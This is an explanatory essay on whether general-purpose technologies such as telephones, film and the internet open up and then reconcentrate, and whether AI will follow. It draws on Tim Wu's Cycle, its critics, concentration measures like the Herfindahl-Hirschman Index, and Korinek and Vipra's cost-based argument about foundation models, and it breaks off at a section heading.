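# Do general-purpose technologies decentralize first and then reconcentrate, and will AI?

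## What the question means and how concentration is measured

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity and the computer are standard examples. When telephones, radios, electric motors, personal computers and websites reached ordinary people and small firms, many observers expected large organisations to lose some of their power. Yet each of these technologies came to depend on a few large suppliers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of whether this sequence of decentralization and reconcentration is a rule or a coincidence.

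A technology can be widely used even if only a few firms supply it. By the end of 2025, half of American workers had used AI at work, according to a Gallup survey cited in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). Yet a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, as *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) points out. Whether AI looks concentrated therefore depends on whether we count its users or the companies that make these machines.

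### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its usual three criteria in 1995. The technology spreads to most sectors. It gets better over time, so its users' costs keep falling. It also makes it easier for those users to invent products and processes of their own. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth only while it is spreading, but a general-purpose technology keeps restarting the process, because each improvement gives its users something new to build on. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, semiconductors and the internet among the historical cases. (Economists shorten the phrase to "GPT", which has nothing to do with the GPT in ChatGPT.)

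Most economists who have tested generative AI against these criteria think it probably qualifies. Estimates of how widely AI is used depend heavily on who is surveyed. The US Census Bureau found about 17 percent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88 percent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the samples, since the Census survey covers very few large corporations and McKinsey's covers many. Large firms seem to use AI far more than small ones. Frequent use is also less common than overall use, with only 13 percent of workers in the Gallup survey using AI daily.

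The evidence on improvement is stronger. A $349 graphics chip, the kind of processor that AI relies on, performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. As evidence that AI leads to further invention, Baily and colleagues point to programming assistants, robot control software and systems that handle health-care paperwork. They call the overall case that AI is a general-purpose technology "suggestive", and Calvino, Haerle and Liu reach a similar view for the OECD in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*. Bresnahan himself was more cautious in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), observing that the early commercial uses of AI were narrow and very profitable and that wider use would take some new innovations. The tools that Baily and colleagues describe look like innovations of that sort, though their effect on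 economy-wide productivity remains uncertain.

None of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology concerns the number of suppliers. A technology could meet all of them with one producer or a thousand, so we can't determine who will control AI by calling it a general-purpose technology.

### Three meanings of "decentralize"

Even engineers have no agreed definition of decentralization. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) give the example of federated learning, a way of training an AI model on many people's devices. Each device learns from its own data and sends only updates to a central server, which combines them. Researchers commonly call this decentralized because the data stay on the devices. But the network connections form a star with one server in the middle, the textbook layout of a centralized system. Szeląg and colleagues conclude that anyone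 who calls a system decentralized must specify in what respect, such as ownership or authority.

A technology decentralizes when its supply, its use or decision-making about it spreads among more independent firms or people. Supply decentralizes when more firms make the technology. Use decentralizes when more people can afford and operate it. Decision-making decentralizes when more people have a say in how it works, what it may do and who may have it. Reconcentration is the return of any of these three to a few firms or people.

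Use, supply, decision-making and profits can move in opposite directions. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) discusses an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs but can also find toxins. Suppose only one company makes the system. If it opens the system to everyone, use spreads, but supply and decisions stay with the company. If the public then gains control over who can use it and chooses to license it to a handful of laboratories, decision-making spreads and use shrinks, but there is still one supplier. A government could also spread the profits by taxing that supplier and sharing out the proceeds, without creating a competitor.

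Companies that promise to "democratize" AI usually mean that more people will be able to use it. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) makes this criticism and compares large AI systems to nuclear power, since only powerful organisations can run them, so users lease access and the owner keeps control. The comparison fits models that people reach through a company's website, but it fits badly when people can download a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, which ran on consumer hardware. In 2023, Meta tried to restrict the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, but Seger and colleagues recount that they were on a public file-sharing network within a week. A model's owner cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Users of these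 two models therefore gained control over many decisions about how to use them, but not the ability to train their successors.

### Scale, networks, layers and platforms

Economies of scale occur when the cost per unit falls as output grows, usually because a fixed cost spreads over more units. If a firm spends $100 million to write a program and then $1 to serve each customer, its cost per customer is $101 with one million customers and $2 with a hundred million. A newcomer with an equally good program but few customers cannot match the price the larger firm can afford to charge. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) notes that AI models are also costly to develop and cheap to copy.

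A network effect comes from the buyers, because the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Network effects favour a single large network, which need not belong to a single large firm. People with different email providers can write to one another because the providers follow common standards. A firm can keep the advantage of a large network for itself when it can refuse to connect its rivals.

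A layer is one step in a supply chain that forms its own market. In AI, applications run on models, models on cloud computing, and cloud computing on chips. One layer can have many competing firms while the next has a single supplier, which then has leverage over everyone who depends on it. The supplier may, for example, refuse to sell to firms that compete with its own business further down the chain, which economists call foreclosure. A merger between layers gives one owner control of both, but it can also lower prices. Akimitsu cites a 1950 result by the economist Joseph Spengler that two monopolists in successive layers, each adding a margin, charge more and produce less than one firm that owns both.

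A platform is a service that other firms must use to reach their customers, on terms set by its owner. In a phone's app store, for example, thousands of independent developers may sell applications, but one company sets the fees and decides whom to admit. Platforms are a major reason people looking at the same industry disagree about whether it is open.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists often measure the concentration of supply with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a market with one. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the calculation is:

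40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, here about 3.3. This is lower than the actual count of four because squaring gives extra weight to the largest firms. The leader makes 40 percent of the sales but contributes more than half of the index. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares (2 × 20 × 10 = 400), to 3,400.

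*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classes a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. A market split equally among five firms scores 2,000 and meets that definition, while one split among six scores 1,667 and does not. If a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, the agencies presume that the merger is unlawful, though the merging firms may try to rebut the presumption. The guideline covers only mergers, so a firm that gains the same market share by growing does not trigger it.

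The threshold for a "highly concentrated" market is a convention, and the agencies have changed it. They set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010, and returned it to 1,800 in 2023, as the legal news site JD Supra reported. The 2023 change made a market of five equal firms "highly concentrated", though the firms themselves had not changed. In February 2025 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the 2023 guidelines would stay in use for the foreseeable future.

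The index also doesn't track which firms hold the shares. If a newcomer drove out the leader in the example above and took over its 40 percent share, the HHI would remain 3,000. An HHI that stays high for years can therefore look like lasting control by the same firms, even in an industry where the leaders are repeatedly replaced.

### Concentration and market power

Market power is a firm's ability to influence the price at which it sells, and usually to keep that price above the cost of producing one more unit. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, stresses that concentration is different from market power and is an outcome of competition, costs and demand together. It can rise whether competition weakens or intensifies.

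The case in which concentration and market power rise together comes from a model named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to make. The average margin, as a fraction of the price, then follows a simple formula:

average margin = HHI ÷ elasticity of demand

Here the shares are written as fractions, so a market with an HHI of 3,000 has a value of 0.30. The elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity is 1.5, the average margin is 20 percent of the price. If buyers can do without the product more easily and the elasticity is 3, the margin is 10 percent. Even in the model most favourable to the HHI, markets with the same HHI can have very different amounts of market power.

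Syverson compares it with a model by Marc Melitz and Gianmarco Ottaviano, in which firms have different costs and sell slightly different products. If buyers become more willing to switch between sellers, perhaps because searching has become easier, firms with high costs lose sales fastest, some of them close, and the lowest-cost producers end up with a larger share. The average margin also falls. In Syverson's version, it varies with the cube root of buyers' reluctance to switch, so if that reluctance drops to an eighth of its former level, the margin halves. Concentration rises and customers are better off. A technology that makes it easier to compare sellers could have this effect.

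How the analyst defines the market matters as much as the choice of model. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, imagine a country in which every city has one locally owned hardware store, until two chains open a branch in each city. If there are a hundred cities of equal size and the chains split sales evenly, the national HHI would rise from 100 to 5,000. But the HHI in each city would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, and shoppers would have two stores to choose from instead of one. It is just as easy to understate concentration. A statistical category that covers all medicines can look competitive even if a single patented drug treats each disease.

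In real data, too, measured concentration depends on how markets are defined. Shapiro and Yurukoglu describe a study by Benkard and colleagues of several hundred American consumer markets, each defined around products that compete with one another. In the median market, the four largest sellers' combined share fell from about 77.5 percent in 1994 to 72.5 percent in 2019. When the researchers grouped the same products into broad sectors, concentration was lower and rising. Their data exclude sales between businesses, which account for most sales of AI chips and cloud computing, so the finding is relevant to AI only as a caution about how to measure concentration.

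Critics think Shapiro and Yurukoglu are too relaxed about competition. A reply in The Sling, an online publication on competition policy, lists concentrated American markets, including online retail, where Amazon takes more than 40 percent of revenue, and internet search, where a federal court found that Google holds a monopoly. These are serious examples, but they do not show a general decline in competition, which is what Shapiro and Yurukoglu dispute. The two accept that competition has weakened in some markets and grown in others.

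A high HHI is more informative when buyers have no alternatives. Akimitsu argues that the index is therefore informative for the steps in making an AI chip, because buyers cannot substitute for any of them. Akimitsu sees the danger there as losing the input altogether, more than paying a higher price for it. Price margins do not capture a supplier's power to cut off its customers. Shapiro and Yurukoglu expressly leave political influence aside because measuring it would take other evidence. A concentrated market may also lead to power concentration, in which a few people or organisations can impose decisions on others without effective checks, but the HHI cannot establish that this has happened.

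### What would count as a yes

A technology fits the sequence only if it had an open phase, a later closing, and an identifiable cause. If one or two firms supplied the technology from the beginning, it had no open phase. The opening and closing must also concern the same thing in the same layer. Comparing a technology's many early users with its few later suppliers does not show that it closed, because the suppliers may have been few all along.

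The cause of an industry's reconcentration determines whether its history is a guide to AI. If the cause was economies of scale, AI may well reconcentrate too, because it also has high fixed costs. If the cause was a government granting an exclusive licence, AI will follow only if some government does the same. Naming a cause also makes the explanation testable, because industries without that cause should not have reconcentrated. The test must include technologies whose supply never reconcentrated, because a list of only famous monopolies would show reconcentration every time, even if it were rare.

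## The view that open industries close, and the reply that nothing fixes the order

The best-known argument for a regular sequence comes from Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia. In *The Master Switch*, Wu (2010) examined the American telephone, radio, film, television and internet industries and concluded that information industries alternate between open and closed, a pattern he called the Cycle. An industry begins as a hobby that almost anyone can take up and becomes a business that one company or cartel controls. It stays closed until an invention or the government reopens it, and the sequence starts again.

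### How an industry closes

In Wu's account, outsiders start the Cycle because established firms have too much to lose. He distinguishes sustaining innovations like the electric typewriter, which improve a product, from disruptive ones like the word processor, which replace it. In the 1870s most inventors in electrical communication were trying to improve the telegraph, where the money was. Alexander Graham Bell's main investor, Gardiner Hubbard, at first dismissed the telephone as a toy. He changed his mind when he saw it could destroy Western Union, the telegraph monopoly, which he regarded as an enemy.

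Wu said in a talk at Harvard Law School that the open period lasts 10 or 15 years. By then customers have tired of unreliable service and amateurish products, and a forceful businessman offers them something better. AT&T sold a telephone connection that always worked, and NBC broadcast better radio programmes. Wu stresses that customers freely choose the future monopolist, and for a while they get an excellent product. The drawbacks appear later. In the 1930s an AT&T engineer, Clarence Hickman, invented magnetic tape and an answering machine, but the company shelved both because it feared that recording would put people off the telephone.

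Wu describes other forces besides better and more uniform service. A firm may hold patents that its rivals cannot work around. It may control distribution, so that rivals can make a product but cannot get it to customers. Or it may win over its regulators, as Wu believes the big broadcasters did with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Wu (2010) also recalled, in *The end of Internet history?*, that the banker J.P. Morgan starved AT&T's competitors of credit in the 1910s.

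Film went through the sequence quickly. Inventors in the United States and Western Europe developed cameras and projectors at about the same time, and many small companies formed to make films or run cheap cinemas. In 1909 Thomas Edison's company and other leading firms pooled their patents to control the American market. Their group, the Edison Trust, sued one independent producer, Carl Laemmle, 289 times in three years. The independents still won. They offered film stars and feature-length films, which the Trust neglected, and in 1915 a federal court ruled against the Trust.

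Some of the winners then closed the industry themselves. Adolph Zukor of Paramount made cinemas that wanted a film with the star Mary Pickford buy the studio's whole year of films, unseen. In 1926 he took over a large chain of cinemas, so that one company made films, distributed them and showed them in more than a thousand cinemas. The major studios kept their cinemas until 1948, when the government won an antitrust case that forced them to sell. Control of distribution had protected Zukor's model for 22 years, compared with the six years that patents protected the Edison Trust.

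In a long 2011 review, *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo find this history less tidy than Wu does. Wu dates film's first open period to the Trust's defeat in 1915. They think the years before 1909 fit his theory much better, and that the independents of 1915 simply replaced one small group of dominant firms with another. On their dating, film did have an open phase that later closed, but patents caused that first closing and distribution caused the second.

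Wu's main worry about closed industries is censorship. In the 1930s the studios adopted the Production Code, which restricted what films could show. Wu argues that religious campaigners could never have imposed it on many independent producers and cinemas. Decherney and colleagues reply that the studios had their own reasons to accept the Code, because it made films more predictable and helped them get past local and foreign censors. Both explanations depend on a few companies being able to set rules for a whole industry.

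### From networks to platforms and AI

Fifteen years later, in *The Age of Extraction*, Wu (2025) applied the argument to companies such as Amazon and Google. The book describes platforms that help other businesses until those businesses depend on them, then take as much of the businesses' income as they can. A platform's power comes from hosting trade, so its owner doesn't need to produce anything sold there. Buyers and sellers each go where the others are, which makes it hard for either group to leave without the other.

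Amazon is his main example, and Kainoa Lowman recounts the figures in a review for Washington Monthly. In 2014 Amazon took about 19 percent of the revenue of independent sellers on its marketplace. It then raised its monthly fees and filled the top of its search results with paid placements, so sellers had to advertise to stay visible. By 2023 its fees averaged more than half of sellers' revenue.

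This closing differs from the one in film. Zukor shut rivals out of cinemas, whereas Amazon still lets independent sellers in but charges them more, so the change would not show up in the number of sellers.

Lowman wanted more cases and supplied some. Google takes about 30 percent of publishers' revenue from the advertising it handles, and Apple's commission on purchases inside iPhone apps reached 30 percent before a court let developers send customers to their own websites. After a steep increase, Uber's share of fares has been between 40 and 70 percent. These charges are high, but Wu's argument holds only if charges rise as dependence grows, and the Amazon and Uber figures are better evidence of that than the Google figure. Kim (2026), reviewing the same book, adds that most of its analysis concerns the United States, a complaint already made about *The Master Switch*.

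AI could break the platforms' hold or strengthen it, and Wu thinks the market is heading towards strengthening it. Microsoft has backed OpenAI and Amazon has backed Anthropic, while Google and Meta build models themselves and already own channels for reaching customers. Investment does not necessarily bring control, so these ties alone do not show that the platforms have absorbed AI. Wu also expects AI to make it harder for customers to leave. In *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, an interview with Columbia Magazine, he said companies will use people's emotional attachment to AI systems to keep them as customers.

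Wu still thinks in terms of a cycle. On a Brookings Institution podcast about the book (Turner Lee and Wu 2025), he said that Silicon Valley set out to fight centralized companies such as IBM and AT&T and has now replaced them. He also imagined an electricity company that kept raising its prices and then allowed only its own refrigerators to be plugged in. He said governments regulate electricity networks heavily to prevent that but have left the technology platforms alone.

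### When users ask for closed products

Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor, described how technology could close without a monopolist's help. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), he called the personal computer and the internet "generative", meaning that anyone can build on them without permission. As the sociologist Paul Starr summarised the argument in The American Prospect, the freedom that lets people write useful programs also lets them write viruses. As the damage mounts, users turn to safe, reliable devices that their sellers still control. Zittrain's examples included the iPhone and the TiVo video recorder, which he called "sterile and tethered", a phrase Reason later quoted against him.

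Wu also says that customers help close an industry, because they prefer the monopolist's better service. But the users in Zittrain's account want protection, which a competitive market could also provide. Suppose ten companies of equal size sold phones and each decided which programs its customers could install. Supply would be decentralized, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 1,000, well below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Decisions about use would still not be decentralized, because no outside programmer could reach a user without the consent of one of the companies.

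Breaking up a dominant firm would reopen an industry that closed in the way Wu describes. It would do little for an industry that closed in the way Zittrain describes, because the smaller firms would still sell the locked products that customers wanted, and making open products safer would do more to reopen it.

### The case against the Cycle

Starr supports net neutrality, as Wu does, and Wu thanks him in the acknowledgments of *The Master Switch*, but Starr's 2011 review of the book is severe. Starr accepts that many industries start out competitive and later consolidate, but he denies that this happens regularly enough to be a law, because Wu never settles on a cause that would make it regular. Wu presents the Cycle in one place as a feature of all human history, in another as a product of capitalism, and elsewhere as peculiar to information industries. These explanations lead to different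 predictions. If capitalism is the cause, the steel and car industries should also go through the Cycle. Mueller (2011), in another review, could not tell whether Wu blamed the economics of information or bad policy.

Wu had given a partial answer in his 2010 article, naming network effects, economies of scale, and the combination of high initial costs with low running costs. He added that powerful people try to keep their power. All of these do cause concentration. Wu also observed that starting a rival to Google had become more expensive, which could explain why an industry closes only after some years. But rising entry costs and strong network effects are features of particular industries. A forecast that depends on them has to start with the costs and customers of the industry in question, because we can infer little from its age.

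Other theories put the stages in a different order. Wu often judges openness by vertical integration, the ownership of several layers by one firm. The economist George Stigler expected young industries to be integrated, because nobody yet sells the unusual inputs they need. He expected specialists to take over those inputs as the market grows, and firms to integrate again only when the industry declines. Decherney and colleagues cite American cable television, where companies that ran the cables also had to pay for the early programmes. By Wu's measure, cable became more open as it matured, because the share of channels that were vertically integrated fell from half in 1990 to 6 percent in 2009.

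Starr's complaint that Wu studies one country in one century matters because other countries provide a test of Wu's account. Wu blames David Sarnoff, the head of the broadcaster RCA, for delaying FM radio in the United States. If Sarnoff was the cause, FM should have spread faster in countries where he had no influence, but it generally did not. Australia began FM broadcasts in 1947, stopped them in 1961 for lack of listeners and started again in 1975. Decherney and colleagues make a similar comparison for television, which Wu says Sarnoff and the FCC held back. Britain launched television in the 1930s, but only 20,000 sets sold there before the war. Neither comparison proves that Sarnoff was harmless, but both suggest that FM and television would have struggled even without his opposition.

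The words "open" and "closed" also change meaning over the course of Wu's history. The first closing of the film industry that he describes brought the Production Code, but the second, when conglomerates bought the studios, brought no comparable censorship. Decherney and colleagues think the second may even have let more kinds of film into the market. They find the same problem in Wu's account of the telephone. In the early 1900s, "open" meant that local telephone companies competed with one another. After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, it meant that other firms could sell long-distance service and equipment to customers whose local company still had no competitors. If one word covers both situations, almost any change in an industry can count as a turn of the Cycle.

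Wu has said that the Cycle is not inevitable, and he admits exceptions. Television never had an open amateur phase. The merger of the internet provider AOL with the media company Time Warner was supposed to close the internet, but instead lost shareholders about $200 billion. Allowing exceptions makes his position more reasonable but harder to test, since a tendency can only be checked by counting how often it holds. Four or five industries, chosen for their striking stories, are too few for that.

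### Structure or rules?

Starr argues that public rules usually matter more for free expression than the number of firms does. The early United States gave its Post Office a monopoly, but Congress required it to carry newspapers cheaply whatever their politics, which helped a lively press grow. Bell's telephone monopoly did not reduce free speech either, because common-carriage rules required the company to serve all customers without discriminating between them or their messages.

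Wu's own history contains a case that supports this. In the disputed presidential election of 1876, Western Union owned the only national telegraph network and carried the reports of a single news agency, the Associated Press. Both favoured the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. The agency ran flattering stories about him and left out scandals, and Western Union secretly helped his campaign. Common carriage did not then apply to the telegraph. Western Union and Bell were both monopolies, so the difference in their conduct suggests that the rules mattered. The comparison is loose, however, because a news agency's reports can influence voters in a way that private telephone calls do not.

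Starr also thinks that Wu leaves out occasions when the government opened a market. In 1941 the FCC made RCA give up one of its two radio networks, which became ABC. Wu treats regulators mostly as accomplices of big firms, yet in *The Master Switch* he proposes a legal requirement to separate the companies that create information, those that carry it and those that make the devices. Starr calls this regulation under another name. Mueller doubts that anyone could draw the lines, since companies such as Google operate in more than one category. By 2025 Wu and Starr had moved close together on remedies, and Wu was openly recommending common-carrier rules and price caps for platforms, along with antitrust cases and limits on the businesses they may enter.

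They still differ on how far anyone can rely on such rules. Decherney and colleagues mention a problem that the political scientist Charles Lindblom called circularity, in which the features that let a company dominate its market may also let it dominate the politicians who regulate it. If that is common, concentrated industries will tend to have weak rules, and market structure will still matter. The Post Office is poor evidence against this because it was a public body with no shareholders to lobby for. Bell is better evidence because it was a private monopoly that operated under common-carriage rules for decades.

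### The claim that digital technology had broken the Cycle

Starr's argument applies to any period. Scott Woolley accepted much of Wu's story about the twentieth century but denied that it applied to the twenty-first. In *The puzzling pessimism of Tim Wu* (2010), he argued that network owners had been powerful because communications capacity was scarce, and that control would pass to users because digital technology had made capacity abundant and cheap.

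Woolley had good evidence. Until a few years earlier, American phone companies had decided which programs a mobile phone could run. Apple and Google broke that control with the iPhone and Android. The regional telephone companies descended from the old Bell monopoly, whose revival alarmed Wu, were also losing their main business. They had lobbied hard for the right to sell long-distance calls, but revenue in that market fell by half between 2000 and 2010, from $109 billion, as people switched to mobile phones and internet calling. Verizon lost 8.6 percent of its landline customers in a single year.

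Wu replied that digital technology had not eliminated network effects or economies of scale. He did not claim to know whether the internet would stay open, but he listed reasons it might, including its design, which separates carrying data from the services that use it, and the venture capital available to challengers. He called 2010 a golden or silver age of openness and warned against assuming it would last.

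Woolley's forecast proved right for telephone companies but not for users. Capacity became abundant and the old networks lost much of their hold, but control reappeared in other layers, where something else was scarce. Making data cheaper to send does not create more phone makers' app stores, search engines or marketplaces full of buyers. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the large technology companies benefited from the internet's openness and then built a closed structure on top of it. Apple's phone shows how this could happen in full view. Woolley saw the phone as a victory for openness because it freed customers from AT&T's restrictions, while Zittrain had already identified it as a closed device. Both were right, because Woolley was describing AT&T's loss of control and Zittrain was describing the control Apple kept.

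Wu's record as a forecaster is good but not perfect. In a 2010 newspaper essay, discussed in CircleID's *The Internet Monopolies?*, he named Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple as dominant when many people still saw them as challengers. He also listed Skype, eBay and Twitter, which few people would now rank with those four. Decherney and colleagues thought in 2011 that Facebook and Netflix were about to challenge Google as Google had challenged Microsoft. Concentration lasted longer than they expected, though Wu could not say in advance which firms would dominate.

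### What each view implies for AI

Only Wu has applied his argument to present-day AI at length. The predictions for the other three follow from what they wrote about earlier technologies.

| View | What should happen with AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Developers get easy access to models and customers at first. After 10 or 15 years a few companies control that access and charge more for it. | Access stays cheap and newcomers keep displacing the leaders, without government action. |
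| Zittrain | After fraud, malware or accidents, users give up models they can modify and choose supervised ones, even when the two are equally capable. | Users keep choosing modifiable models after serious incidents. |
| Starr | Access and prices differ between countries according to their laws, even where the technology is the same. | Countries with very different laws end up with the same gatekeepers on the same terms. |
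| Woolley | As computing gets cheaper, suppliers multiply and lose control over their users. | Computing gets cheaper and a few suppliers keep control. |

Low prices today would not refute Wu, because in his account platforms treat their customers well until those customers depend on them. The fees that AI companies charge businesses built on their models are therefore more informative over several years than at any one time. Wu's timetable would also allow AI's open phase to last until 2037, if it began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

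Testing Zittrain's mechanism requires comparing open-weight and closed models of similar quality. If users leave open-weight models because the closed ones are more capable, ordinary competition on quality explains the move, which fits Wu's account better. A move towards closed models just after a security scare, with no change in relative quality, would support Zittrain's account.

Starr's view is the hardest to test on AI alone. He would not be surprised if AI became concentrated, since he agrees that many industries do. Comparing countries would help test his view, but the same few American companies supply much of the world, and they may apply one country's rules everywhere because that is easier. Whether closing is regular enough to forecast depends on how often industries close, and AI, even if it is a very large industry, adds only one case.

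## The view that AI is concentrated by its costs from the start

Wu's Cycle begins with a period in which almost anyone can take up a new technology as a hobby. Hobbyists do not train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and some writers conclude that AI never had such a period because the cost of building models has kept out nearly everyone from the beginning. If they are right, AI could be highly concentrated without having followed the Cycle, and the history of film or radio would be a poor guide to it.

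*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) makes the economic argument for this view. It studies foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

### A large bill before the first sale

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a foundation model into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the model, is a large fixed cost. The research group Epoch estimated that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each job. Serving customers is then cheap. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) of output from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to the cost of producing them.

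The average cost of a unit is therefore:

average cost = training cost ÷ units sold + serving cost per unit

Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving costs $1 per unit. A firm that sells a billion units has an average cost of $1 + $1 = $2. A firm that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $10 + $1 = $11. If the smaller firm had to match a price of $2, it would lose $9 on each unit, or $900 million in all.

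These numbers are invented, but the training cost is plausible. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled each year for 15 years. At that rate, the cost of training a frontier model would rise from $130 million in 2023 to $1.2 billion in 2025. They add that the growth must slow eventually, since no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

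A small firm can often survive by specialising, but foundation models make this harder because they have economies of scope. One fixed cost covers many products, since the same model can edit prose, plan a holiday and check computer code. In the example, a firm that sells 100 million units in each of ten fields has an average cost of about $2, while a rival that trains its own model for only one field still has an average cost of $11. The specialist would need to train a much cheaper model or build on another firm's.

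Shortages of chips, data and skilled people raise the cost of entry further. When Korinek and Vipra were writing, one company, Nvidia, sold nearly all the specialised chips for data centres. Publishers had begun to block the programs that collect training text, and one study found that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's. Developers can replace some of the missing text with model-generated text, but that takes more computing. Researchers also prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. A firm that can afford enough chips will therefore deal with the other two shortages more easily.

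### Tipping and vertical integration

A market tips when one firm's lead attracts so many customers that its rivals can no longer catch up. Korinek and Vipra think AI could repeat the history of the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be the survivor. The number of firms then fell sharply while the industry's output kept growing, a pattern called a shakeout. The one or few platforms left could charge monopoly prices.

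AI has only some of the features that made those markets tip. It has large economies of scale, and its users, like the platforms' users, are slow to switch. But its network effects are weak, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. Developers can learn from their users' data, though Korinek and Vipra do not consider this the main source of better models.

They also describe a cause of tipping that the platforms did not have. AI models help programmers build the next generation of models, so the developer with the best model may improve fastest and pull further ahead, as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

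Vertical integration could concentrate power even if several models remain competitive. A company that already dominates cloud computing could favour its own or a partner's models and deny computing power to the rest. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, but was also developing its own models. They warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Companies can also integrate AI into products they already sell, as Google and Microsoft do with their office software.

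A large company can absorb a rival without formally buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that these firms had realised how few developers the market could support.

They accept that integration can lower prices, so they do not treat all of it as harmful. The danger is greatest when a developer has nowhere else to buy computing power or find customers. In that case, a good model at a good price would not be enough to keep it in business.

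### Why a price war can end in concentration

The same paper describes a highly competitive market. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in a public contest in which users compare answers. The leading models were so similar that users would prefer OpenAI's best to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices had fallen so far that they barely covered the cost of serving customers.

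Competition has increased since then. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow.

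The supply of models became less concentrated after 2023, which counts against the view that AI was closed from the start. But the market was open mainly to people with a great deal of money, whereas Wu's open periods included amateurs. Korinek and Vipra call the market contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", and xAI had a very rich founder and close ties to his social network, X.

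A price war does not rule out later concentration either. Suppose two firms have each spent $1 billion on equally good models that cost $1 per unit to serve. The training money is gone whatever they charge, so each firm is better off making any sale above $1 than losing it. They undercut each other until the price is close to $1, and neither firm recovers much of its $1 billion. A firm without other profits or patient investors then cannot pay to train its next model and has to drop out, and the survivor can raise prices. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, but a company that sells only AI could not do that for long.

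The number of firms that can cover their costs depends on the size of the market as well as the cost of training. If they share sales equally:

largest number of firms = (price − serving cost) × total units sold ÷ training cost

If each unit sells for $3 and costs $1 to serve, and customers buy a billion units, the market can support two firms with training costs of $1 billion each. If training costs double and nothing else changes, it can support only one. If sales double as well, it can support two again. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the cost of frontier models or the expected profits from them will grow faster, and their forecast depends heavily on the answer.

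Anthropic's accounts suggest that sales have so far grown fast enough to support at least one developer that isn't part of a large technology company. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion and its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter at 11 percent. Anthropic could not have achieved these results at the prices Korinek and Vipra described in 2024, which barely covered serving costs.

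The same accounts show how much a new rival might have to raise. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to about $800 billion of computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its commitments much lower, at $441 billion, but few companies could match even that. Several very large developers can be profitable in a market that small ones can't afford to enter.

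If many of today's developers fail, AI models will have followed the historical sequence, with a few years of wider competition and then reconcentration because of economies of scale. Korinek and Vipra's argument is therefore a reason to expect AI to reconcentrate, but it does not show that AI was concentrated from the start.

### The internet in reverse

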